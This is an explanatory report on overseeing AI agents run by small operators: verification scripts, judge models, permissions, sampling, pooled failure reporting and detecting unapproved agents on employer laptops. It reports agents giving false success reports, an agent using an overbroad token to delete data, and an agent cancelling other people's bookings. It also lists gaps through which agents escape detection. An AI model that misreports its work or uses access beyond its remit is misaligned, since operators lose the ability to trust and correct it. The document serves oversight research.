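Checking the result is more dependable than relying on the agent's description of it. After each run, a short script could search the florist's sent folder for the confirmation email and check that the stock sheet contains the new number. This would catch an email the agent reported but never sent. Writing the script would take the freelancer perhaps an afternoon, and it would need some repairs whenever the mailbox or spreadsheet changes.

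Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have saved the roses, because 30 minus 24 is 6 and the sheet showed 6. Finding a mistake about units requires information from outside the computer. Every evening, the florist could count the stock of one kind of flower, chosen at random, and compare it with the sheet. This takes two minutes but covers only one row.

Advani tested five language models as judges, using several sets of instructions, by having them read each agent's run and decide whether it had succeeded. The judges did poorly because they too were misled by confident closing messages. When each method could flag 10 per cent of runs for a person to read, the best judge caught 13 per cent of false successes, while a simple statistical program that scored runs by the words they contained caught 72 per cent. Current models might do better than these judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet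 4.5.

If the florist's 500 monthly runs resembled Advani's, the statistical program would flag 50. About 25 of these would be false successes and 25 would be false alarms, and the program would miss around 10 other false successes. It takes about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, so computing costs are negligible. Preparing it is harder, because a program trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks until it had 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind of outcome. The florist would first have to find her examples by hand.

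Logs need little storage. If each run produced 20 kilobytes of text, a month of logs would take up 10 megabytes, less than a few phone photos. The log will contain customers' names and addresses, so the florist should delete it after a set period, long enough for slow errors to show up but no longer than she needs. Logs also don't reveal errors unless somebody reads them. If, in the earlier illustration, logs and a separate login for the agent raised the chance of a trace to 0.95 and of a link to 0.9, reports would rise from 3 to about 13 per 1,000. That number is still small because somebody has to look and recognise the error.

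Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from errors that nobody catches. Railway offered tokens that worked for only one project, but the token the agent found gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process hadn't made the right choice obvious, which is an obstacle for operators without technical staff. The florist's agent needs permission to read and write the stock column and send email, but not to delete anything.

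Permissions can't prevent errors within the permitted task, such as an agent entering the wrong number in a cell it is allowed to edit. They also work only if the service enforces them. Even if Andrew had given his agent only his own gym login, the agent could still have used it to cancel other people's bookings.

Making actions reversible gives the operator more time to notice an error. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The florist could similarly keep old versions of her stock sheet, although that wouldn't bring back a customer the agent had already turned away.

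She could also read a random sample of runs. If 10 of the month's 500 contain an error, reading 25 gives her about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one, and she would need to read about 100 for a 90 per cent chance. At three minutes each, reading 25 runs takes an hour and a quarter, and reading 100 takes five hours. If she recognises only half of the errors she reads, her chance of finding one among 25 runs drops to a little over 20 per cent. Sampling is a weak way to catch rare errors, but it lets her estimate the error rate without relying on complaints. She can also find a common fault by sampling, though with only her own runs she may miss a pattern that would be obvious across many shops.

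All these checks except the limits on permissions happen after the agent has acted. Real-time monitoring can stop the agent or bring in a person sooner. According to *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI, the need for such monitoring depends on how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, and how much the agent is able to do. The florist's agent handles low-stakes flower orders with only a few fixed tools, which reduces the need for monitoring, but it also sends emails and overwrites data, both of which the report lists as irreversible.

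She probably can't afford full monitoring, which Partnership on AI warns can cost about as much as running the agent. But a single rule costs almost nothing. The script could pause any order that takes more than half of the recorded stock of a flower and ask her to confirm it. The order for 24 roses would have taken 80 per cent of the recorded 30, so she would have seen the mistake before the agent changed the sheet. On Valentine's Day the same rule might interrupt her every few minutes, and she would soon start approving orders without reading them. Partnership on AI also cautions that a badly tuned monitor can overwhelm people as well as miss failures.

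The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, gives individuals stricter advice. In a notice about the gym case, it recommended using agents only for low-risk tasks, without broad access, and having a person review and approve what they do, particularly where other people may be affected. A rule that the agent must ask before cancelling anything would have protected the stranger with little extra work for Andrew, if the software enforced it. Approving every step would have been safer still, but Andrew used an agent because booking was a chore, and he would still have had to do most of that work.

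## Why do many small operators miss a pattern that one large operator would see?

Even if the florist logged and read every run and recognised every error, she could still miss a pattern because her agent runs too rarely. A fault that affects one run in several thousand might occur about once a year in her shop, and a single odd order looks like bad luck. A company with a million runs a month would encounter the same fault several times a day.

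### Two thousand florists

Suppose 2,000 shops each run an agent like the florist's 500 times a month, and a particular failure occurs in 1 run out of 5,000. Together the shops have a million runs and about 200 failures a month, but each shop has on average only one failure every ten months.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing a certain number of rare events in a period, as long as the events happen independently of each other. If the average number is λ, the chance of exactly k events is

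P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With λ = 0.1, the chance of no failures is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5 per cent. The chance of exactly one is a tenth of that, about 9 per cent, which leaves about 0.5 per cent for two or more.

| | One shop | One operator with all the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a month | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected failures a month | 0.1 | 200 |
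| Chance of seeing any in a month | 9.5% | Practically 100% |
| Chance of seeing two or more | 0.5% | Practically 100% |
| Average time between failures | 10 months | 3.6 hours |

In a typical month, about 1,810 shops don't see the failure, 181 see it once, and nine see it at least twice. Only those nine have any sign that it repeats, and the next month's nine will mostly be different shops.

Suppose an update doubles the failure rate. The operator with all the runs normally has about 13.3 failures every two days. The usual variation in a Poisson count, its standard deviation, is the square root of its average, or about 3.7 here. After the update, the operator expects 26.7 failures in two days, more than three standard deviations above normal. At the normal rate, 27 or more failures would occur in fewer than one in a thousand two-day periods.

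The florist now expects one failure every five months instead of every ten. She would need 4,000 days, or about eleven years, to collect as much evidence as the large operator gets in two days.

All of this assumes that somebody recognises every failure. In the earlier example of a small operator, only 3 errors in 1,000 led to a report. A pool that relied on such reports would receive 0.6 reports a month from the million runs and need almost two years to collect the same evidence.

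The calculation also assumes the failures are spread evenly across the shops. If all 200 came from 20 shops that count flowers in bunches, each would have ten a month, and its owner would probably notice without help. Pooling is most useful for faults that are rare at every shop.

### What 500 clean runs show

After a month of 500 runs without a failure, the florist can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of 500 clean runs is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.6 per cent. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation, and puts the 95 per cent upper limit at roughly 3/n after n runs without a failure.

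Her limit of 0.6 per cent is 30 times the true rate of 0.02 per cent. To rule out anything above the true rate, she would need 15,000 runs without a failure, which would take 30 months. She would expect three failures in that time, so she would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

Medical researchers often use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, the florist can't count 500 runs as error-free if nobody checked them.

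### One fault in many shops

The 2,000 shops' failures may not be independent, as assumed so far, because the shops might use the same model, the same MCP server or the same template bought from one developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when many applications rely on one model, its faults can spread to all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers might cover agents, raises the same concern about flaws in widely used protocols such as MCP.

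Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this can happen. On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer prompts, which made some answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Two other bugs with different symptoms had also appeared in late August.

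The florist's agent makes about four requests per run, or 2,000 a month. If it had used Sonnet 4, about 16 requests a month would have gone to the wrong servers even at the lower rate. Most might have done no harm, but if one had led to a wrong order, the florist would have had no reason to connect it with a bug at Anthropic or a wrong order in another shop.

A large operator has an advantage only if it can tell which runs failed. Anthropic handled all this traffic but still took most of August to open an investigation. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, the company's tests didn't pick up the problem, and privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. It knew how many requests it had served but had no reliable count of bad answers.

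Even a weak common cause makes the total number of failures much less steady. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of an average across N agents:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second does not. For the 2,000 shops, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 21 times what it would be if the agents failed independently. The monthly total would then typically differ from 200 by about 65 failures instead of 14.

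If failures rise and fall together, a pool that bases its alarm threshold on the Poisson distribution will get more alarms than the theory predicts. Some of those alarms will point to a real common cause, such as a bad update. Others may only reflect an event such as Valentine's Day, when every florist's agent receives unusual orders at once.

The common cause can also be bad information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market and found that prices stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were AI agents. But when every agent read the same deliberately misleading commentary, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than in the baseline. Even an honest mistake in a wholesaler's price list could similarly affect many florists' agents, whichever models they used.

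### How similar are different models' mistakes?

The shops might seem safer if they used models from different companies. But different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

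Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then measured how much more 38 models agreed than those estimates would predict. They also compared the patterns in the models' writing by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Variety among models therefore seems to reduce shared failure, but even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would predict.

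In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but it was often outvoted. If the florist asked a second model to check the first, the second might well approve the mistake.

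Different language models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human figures come from other questions and a surprising event pushes everybody's error in the same direction.

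More capable models may be more alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the parts of their trades that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. These parts matched more closely between more capable models, but sharing a provider made no clear difference. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found more agreement between models from the same company. Ross and colleagues had only 21 pairs of models, so they could easily have missed a modest provider effect.

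None of these tests involved an agent that uses tools to do a small firm's work. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran a closer test in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They asked coding agents, with various models and three programming languages, to write the same program from the same specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screening, and they ran those programs on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

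Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The researchers traced some other failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. The florist's unlabelled column is similarly ambiguous, and another company's model could misread it too, because the unit would still be missing.

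### When agents fail in different ways

The same experiment also provides evidence that coding agents don't always share failures. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 158 pairs of programs written by different agents. In 87 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, but in 50 their failures were not positively correlated. When the researchers took majority votes among groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the 387, so much of the gain came from outvoting it, but voting could only help because the programs didn't all fail on the same inputs.

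If small agents are this varied, a pool may contain many kinds of failure and few examples of each. Suppose the 200 monthly failures across all 2,000 shops are split evenly among 100 kinds, so that each kind occurs about twice a month. If one kind doubles, the total rises from 200 to 202, which nobody would notice. Someone tracking that kind separately would need nearly seven months to collect as much evidence as the pool had in two days when all the failures were alike.

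Tracking 100 kinds separately also creates more false alarms. If each kind has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in each period, the chance of at least one false alarm per period is almost 10 per cent. The pool could use a stricter threshold, but it would then take even longer to detect a real change.

Pooling would still be better than working alone, since a single shop would expect to see any one of these failures about once in 83 years. But the pool would be more useful as a catalogue than as an alarm. The florist could look up an odd failure and find that another shop had seen it. Whether a real pool would work more like a catalogue or an alarm depends on how much small agents have in common, which nobody seems to have measured.

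### What a pool would need

Each operator would have to send three kinds of information.

| Information | Purpose | The florist's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs, including in months without failures | Turns a count of failures into a rate | 500 |
| Failures, under common labels | Shows that two shops had the same problem | 1, "wrong unit" |
| Versions of the model, tools and script, with dates | Helps to find the cause | Model name and version; spreadsheet interface; script last changed on 3 May |

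Run counts matter most from operators that saw no failures. If only the 190 shops that saw a failure send in their figures, the total is 200 failures in 95,000 runs. That is a rate of 0.21 per cent, more than ten times the true rate.

Common labels are hard to apply consistently. One florist might record the roses as "wrong unit", another as "turned a customer away" and a third as "stock sheet wrong", each describing a different stage of the same error. Labels that are too broad group unrelated failures, and labels that are too narrow split one fault into several that each look rare. A short list of labels with an example of each would probably work better than asking florists to diagnose the cause.

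A model's name isn't enough to identify a version. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent and related products between 4 March and 16 April 2026. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, another contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and the last told the model to write less. None affected developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Two agents could both use Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week and have different problems.

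The changes reached different users at different times, so from the outside they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". An analyst could have separated them more easily if each failure had been recorded with its date and product version. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find and fix the faults.

The data also has to go to someone operators trust. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should take the lead because they can require companies to report and act as a neutral party. Florists might be more willing to report to a trade association, but it may not have anyone who can analyse the data. An insurer has a strong financial interest in spotting a fault that could affect thousands of customers at once, but the florist may suspect that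 it would use her reports to raise her premium. Model providers are also natural candidates because they already handle traffic from many small operators.

### A precedent in drug safety

Medicine has decades of experience with a similar problem. One doctor may see a rare side effect once in a career and have no way to know that the drug caused it. Many countries therefore collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects, and analysts search the combined reports for patterns.

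The approach can work, as *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* shows. The paper describes a search for side effects in children, using the large international database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre analyses. The search found several clinically relevant problems, three of which led to new information on the drugs' labels.

The reports usually don't include the total number of runs, so analysts often compare shares of reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. Suppose 10 per cent of the reports about one version of a model mention wrong units, compared with 2 per cent of the reports about all other versions. The share is five times as high for the first version, and analysts can calculate this without knowing how many runs there were. They can use the method to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how often the failure happens.

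The pool also depends on who reports and why. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* cites an estimate that people report only about 6 per cent of side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration's database. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* puts the figure for Britain's Yellow Card scheme at less than 10 per cent. At a 6 per cent reporting rate, the 2,000 shops would produce 12 reports a month, and the pool would need about a month to collect the evidence that took two days with complete data.

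Low reporting would be easier to correct if it were constant. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* lists several reasons why it isn't, and each could plausibly affect agents too:

- Notoriety: reports rise once a problem attracts attention. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, people might report more deleted files even if agents deleted no more than before.
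- The ripple effect: attention to one drug increases reports about similar drugs. One model's bad publicity could do the same to its rivals.
- The Weber effect: reports rise just after a drug's launch and then decline. A new model could appear to improve when its users had merely stopped reporting.
- Masking: heavy reporting about other drugs hides a problem. If a rival model had a well-known fault with units, the comparison share might rise from 2 to 10 per cent, and the first version would no longer stand out.

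A dramatic failure might also be counted three times in a pool if the operator, a customer and someone who read about it in the news each report it.

Because of such biases, regulators don't want companies to use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance recommends using the rule of three with clinical trial data, even though this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A pool of agents could do better if it collected run counts automatically, since software can count runs more easily than a health service can count the pills patients take.

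Agents are harder to track than drugs in other ways. A drug's packet gives its name and dose, and the active ingredient stays the same for years. But the florist may not know which version of a model answered an email last Tuesday, and her provider may have changed the surrounding software since. Many drug reports also come from doctors, who are trained to recognise side effects.

### Why the florist might not join

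The florist's monthly figures are only counts, labels and versions, so she wouldn't need to share her customers' personal details. To find the cause of a failure, though, somebody may have to read the prompt and the tool results. A sensible pool could collect counts from everyone and request logs only after an alarm, from shops with the relevant failure. The florist could remove customers' names from her logs first, or ask their permission.

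Businesses may also want to keep the counts themselves private. Stein and colleagues note that figures on where and how much people use AI can reveal opportunities to competitors. Failure counts are even more sensitive, because a rival could quote them to customers, and a careful business that recognises more of its errors would look worse than a careless one. Publishing only combined figures would help. But Stein and colleagues warn that complete secrecy has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries.

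Even with perfect confidentiality, the florist gains little by contributing. Her data is one part in 2,000, so the pool would issue a warning almost as soon without her. If it publishes its warnings, she can read them without contributing.

Each shop also has little money at stake. Suppose a failure costs a shop a $50 order. Doubling the failure rate adds 0.1 failures a month per shop, or $5 a month. If the florist spends ten minutes a month filling in a form and her time is worth $20 an hour, the form costs her $3.33 every month. In return, she avoids losing $5 a month only in the few months when the failure rate has doubled. For flower orders, a pool that relies on forms probably isn't worth it. It would make more sense for agents that handle medication or payroll, where one failure can cost far more.

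Automatic reporting would take less effort. A few lines in the script could send the number of runs and the versions each month, so the florist would only have to add the failures she had noticed. A company that sells the same order-taking agent to many shops could do this for all of them. Payment companies give Britain's Office for National Statistics combined figures in a similar way, and Stein and colleagues suggest that arrangement as a model. In return, the company could offer contributors an early warning or a lower price.

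Voluntary reporting schemes would mostly miss home-made scripts. They tend to attract organisations that are already careful, whose failure rates may not represent everyone else's. Governments could make reporting compulsory, but a regulator would first have to know who was running an agent. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data at scale would be difficult if many small operators ran open models on their own hardware.

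## Can an organisation find the agents on its own machines?

A regulator can't easily discover who is running an agent, but an employer seems better placed to, because it owns its staff's laptops. Suppose the wholesaler that supplies the florist has 300 employees, and an accounts clerk has written a 40-line script that reads growers' invoices and enters the amounts in a spreadsheet. The script calls a hosted model and uses a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, to convert each PDF into text. The clerk hasn't told the IT department, mostly because she didn't think to.

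Her script is a new form of shadow IT, which is technology that employees use without the IT department's approval. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies which concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimate how much of it their organisations have. They built and tested an open-source program, Agent Detector, to find out whether an employer can detect unapproved agents on Windows laptops. It found most of the agents in their test, but home-made scripts like the clerk's leave the least evidence.

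### What network monitoring and inventories miss

Two checks that many companies already run are not much help in finding a home-made agent. Companies monitor connections from their network to the internet and compare them with a list of known services. They also keep software inventories, which record the programs installed on each computer.

| Agent | Network monitoring | Software inventory |
|---|---|---|
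| Script of a few dozen lines | Shows a connection to a model provider, but not which program made it | Shows only Python, the ordinary program that runs the script |
| Script that uses a relay | Shows a connection to an unfamiliar web address | Shows only Python |
| Script that uses a local model | Shows no request to a model, because none leaves the laptop | May show the program that runs the model, but not the script |

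Even a connection to a well-known model provider may not reveal much. If the wholesaler's sales team has an approved program that calls the same provider, the clerk's script looks the same on the network. A relay, which forwards requests under its own web address, may not be on anyone's list. Microsoft's list for this purpose covers more than 31,000 applications, but the tool that uses it can't find applications that aren't listed. Laptops also spend much of their time outside the company's network, where many monitoring systems can't detect their traffic.

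Even when traffic is encrypted, the size and timing of the data can help identify the agent that produced it. Canale and Soulis cite one system that identified agents from recorded traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But an employer would need equipment on the network path and models trained to recognise each agent, and would get a probability rather than the name of a program and its user. Similar methods can also be used to infer what people are discussing with a model, which an employer doesn't need to know to list its agents.

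Microsoft now offers a tool that looks for agents on the laptop itself, but it works from a list of named products, so it would likely miss the clerk's unnamed script.

### Behavioural twins

If a program has no name, the IT department could look at what it does. Security software has long caught unknown malware this way, for example by flagging a document editor that starts a shell. The clerk's script keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so does "npm install", a routine command that developers use to add packages of code to a project.

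Canale and Soulis turn this difficulty into a general argument. They describe a running program p by two sets of observations:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, such as the other programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), consists of the names and addresses that show which software it is and which services it contacts.

The clerk's script, a, could have a copy, b, that contacts an ordinary currency website instead of a model but otherwise does exactly the same things. The two are behavioural twins, because β(a) = β(b) while ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so it must either flag both and raise a false alarm about the currency script, or flag neither and miss the agent.

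The argument is true by definition, so its practical importance depends on how closely real programs resemble agents. Canale and Soulis concede that ordinary programs rarely behave exactly like agents. A language model sends its answer in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command soon after the answer ends. A detector could use both of these behavioural patterns. The argument therefore rules out only detectors that can't distinguish an agent's behaviour from an ordinary program's, such as the simple rules that Canale and Soulis tested.

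### Combining the evidence

Identity has the opposite weakness. A connection to a model service shows that a program uses a model, but a chat program makes the same connection and never does anything except answer. Canale and Soulis therefore combine identity with behaviour, and add whatever else an agent leaves on the machine. They sort the evidence into six layers:

- Identity: the program's name, location and publisher.
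- Runtime: the command that started the program, and the other programs it has started.
- Network: the services to which it is connected.
- Installation: records of installed programs, extensions and packages.
- Configuration: settings files, including lists of MCP servers and any setting that sends requests to a different model address.
- History: Windows' records of recently used programs, and the dates on an agent's own history folders.

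They also divide agents and related software into nine classes, which differ in how much evidence they leave.

| Class | Example | Layers with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | All except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | All except runtime |
| Agents and assistants added to a code editor | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
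| Programs that run local models | Ollama | All six |
| Browsers and browser extensions with agents | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | The clerk's script | Runtime, network |
| Supporting software | MCP servers | Runtime, configuration |

On the test laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, while a short Python agent written for the test left evidence of only a connection and a shell.

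Agent Detector's main rule flags a program as a probable agent if it both communicates with a model and has started a shell or similar program, either directly or through another program. The detector recognises model services using a catalogue with 184 entries. An address alone often doesn't identify the service, because many providers use content-delivery networks, which carry traffic for unrelated websites from the same addresses. The detector therefore checks the laptop's DNS cache, a temporary record of the names the laptop has looked up and the addresses it received. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only its own service uses, so the detector can identify a connection to that range without the cache.

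This rule would catch the clerk's script while it was running, if the detector recognised the model service. If an employee of the wholesaler ran a copy of the florist's agent, the rule would miss it, because that agent sends requests to a mailbox and a spreadsheet service and never starts a shell. If the agent called Claude through Anthropic's own service, the connection alone would still produce a medium-confidence finding. If it called a provider behind a shared network, the detector would record a low-confidence finding and wouldn't alert anybody. Whether the employer learns about the agent could therefore depend on which model provider it uses.

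### The test and its results

Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads on one Windows laptop. The components were AI software that isn't an agent by itself, such as an MCP server with no model attached. The benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five ordinary programming tasks and a script that had inherited a setting meant for AI programs.

The synthetic agents did no real work. Most of them contacted a model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. The researchers let each program settle for eight seconds and then observed it for 24 seconds, during which Agent Detector scanned the laptop three times. They repeated the whole test five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times with an administrator's.

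For comparison, they tried a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. The narrower rule flagged any interpreter (a program such as Python that runs scripts) that had a secure internet connection and had started a shell. The broader rule applied to all programs. The table gives the results for an ordinary user, and counts a program as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the five runs.

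| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". They also missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. When applied to the laptop's everyday software, the broader rule flagged a popular code editor and the Windows file manager. An IT department that used this rule would soon flag many people who had done nothing unusual.

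Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator permissions it found only 11. The researchers had also corrected the program after seeing earlier results. One version had raised a false alarm about the script with the inherited setting, and the next had missed all four agents whose providers use shared networks. The final results for that script and those four agents show that the corrections worked, but not how well the detector would do on programs its developers hadn't seen.

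The test was also small. Nine benign workloads produced no false alarms, and the method that put an upper limit on the florist's error rate after 500 clean runs gives an upper limit of about 28 per cent for the false-alarm rate here. That limit assumes the nine are a random sample of office software, but the researchers chose them to be difficult in particular ways. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank detectors, and present it as a guide to the kinds of agent each method can find.

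### Agents that the detector missed

In further trials, Canale and Soulis tried cases that they expected to be hard, and the detector failed in several ways.

- Undeclared relays: one agent reached its model through a relay whose address appeared only inside the script. Nothing identified the relay as a model service, so the detector ignored it.
- Short-lived agents: another ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Windows' history showed that Python had run, but not what it had done.
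- Linux subsystem: a third ran inside WSL 2, a feature of Windows that runs Linux in a virtual machine. Windows' lists of programs and connections don't include what happens in there.
- Expired address records: agents that kept one connection open became unrecognisable once the provider's name dropped out of the DNS cache. Across four providers, the detector recognised the connection in 168 of 288 scans over six minutes, and in none after 295 seconds.

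The last problem matters because Agent Detector normally scans once an hour. OpenAI's address records expire within a minute, so the detector could easily miss an agent that had been connected to OpenAI for hours.

Many agents also work in bursts. The researchers ran one that called Claude every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls, then scanned the laptop 40 times at random intervals. The detector reported the agent in 15 scans (38 per cent), each time relying on Anthropic's dedicated addresses. It detected the connection and a shell together in only four scans, so it would probably have found the agent about 10 per cent of the time if the provider had been behind a shared network.

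These rates give a rough idea of what the wholesaler could expect. Suppose the clerk's script runs 500 times a month for 30 seconds each time, or about 4.2 hours in total. If the wholesaler scanned every hour, at times unrelated to the script's runs, about 4.2 scans a month would happen during a run. If each of those scans had a 38 per cent chance of detecting the script, the chance of at least one detection in a month would be about 80 per cent. At 10 per cent per scan, it would be about 34 per cent.

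Suppose a colleague uses a similar script once a month to prepare the payroll. The chance that a scan finds it in a given month is (30 / 3,600) × 0.38, or about 0.3 per cent. The employer's list would therefore consist mostly of agents that run often, although a mistake in the payroll could do more harm than most of the clerk's mistakes.

More frequent scans would help and would use little processor time. In the test, a scan took about 154 milliseconds but used 406 milliseconds of processor time, because several parts of the processor worked at once. Scanning every five minutes would use about two minutes of processor time a day and raise the chance of finding the payroll script to about 4 per cent a month. Varying the scan times slightly would also help, since a script that always starts on the hour might never be running during a scan that always starts at half past.

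Continuous recording would be better still for short runs. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool, can log each program that starts, each network connection and each domain name a program looks up. The IT department could then search for programs that looked up a model service and later started a shell, even if they finished within seconds. Canale and Soulis recommend using this alongside scanning but didn't test it, and it would produce far more data to store and search.

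Finding an agent doesn't reveal whether it has made a mistake. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or results, so it can't show whether the clerk's script entered an invoice correctly. It could still help link errors to agents. If the spreadsheet's history shows the clerk's name beside a wrong amount, an IT department that knows about the script can ask whether the script made the change. The scans also help to establish the number of agents per operator, one of the missing terms in the denominator. They don't count runs, but once the employer knows about the script, it can ask the clerk to keep an activity log.

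### Could unapproved tools multiply by themselves?

Detection would become more urgent if agents began to create other agents. Employees already use coding agents to write scripts and automations, and some of what they write can call a model itself. Canale and Soulis call all such creations artefacts, and suggest a simple model of how their number might grow in an organisation:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

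| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X(t) | Unapproved artefacts in month t |
| A(t) | Employees who use an unapproved agent |
| ρ | Artefacts that each of these employees creates per month |
| δ | Share of artefacts that people remove or abandon each month |
| φ | Share of artefacts that are agents themselves |
| σ | New artefacts that each of those agents creates per month without a person's involvement |

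Suppose a fifth of the artefacts are agents (φ = 0.2) and each agent creates a new artefact every two months (σ = 0.5). Then σφ = 0.10, so 100 artefacts produce 10 more each month. If people retire only 5 of the 100 each month, the total grows by 5 per cent a month and doubles about every 14 months, even if employees stop creating anything. In the model, the total grows exponentially when σφ > δ, because agents then create artefacts faster than the organisation retires them.

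If people retire 15 of the 100, the total eventually settles. To find the settling point, set X(t+1) and X(t) to the same value, X, and assume that all N employees use an unapproved agent:

X = (1 − δ + σφ) X + ρN

X / N = ρ / (δ − σφ)

With ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.15 and σφ = 0.10, this gives 0.5 / 0.05, or 10 artefacts per employee, so the wholesaler would have 3,000. That is ten times the level that Canale and Soulis use to illustrate ordinary shadow IT. An organisation can therefore be safely below the threshold and still have far more unapproved tools than before.

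Near the threshold, a small change in the retirement rate has a large effect on the result. Retiring 11 per cent of artefacts a month instead of 15 would raise the settling point to 50 per employee, and retiring 20 per cent would lower it to 5.

All these values are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and don't claim that any organisation has crossed the threshold. In most offices σ may be close to zero, since a script that reads invoices doesn't need to write other scripts. With σ = 0 and the other values unchanged, the total would settle at about 3.3 artefacts per employee. The model also leaves out limits on growth, such as budgets and the number of tasks worth automating. It is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how many artefacts there will be.

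Agent Detector would also help with only some of these artefacts. If the clerk's coding agent wrote an ordinary script that renames files, the script would count towards X but would never contact a model, so the IT department would have to find it some other way.

### Informing employees or blocking agents

Agent Detector warns users about agents their employer hasn't approved, but it never blocks an agent. The notice names the detected tools and links to the company's policy. The user has to tick a box to close it, and it returns at every scan that still finds the agent.

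Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. If the company blocks the agents it can see, these people may move to personal devices, where the company cannot see what they run. Companies that want to block a program already have other tools for that.

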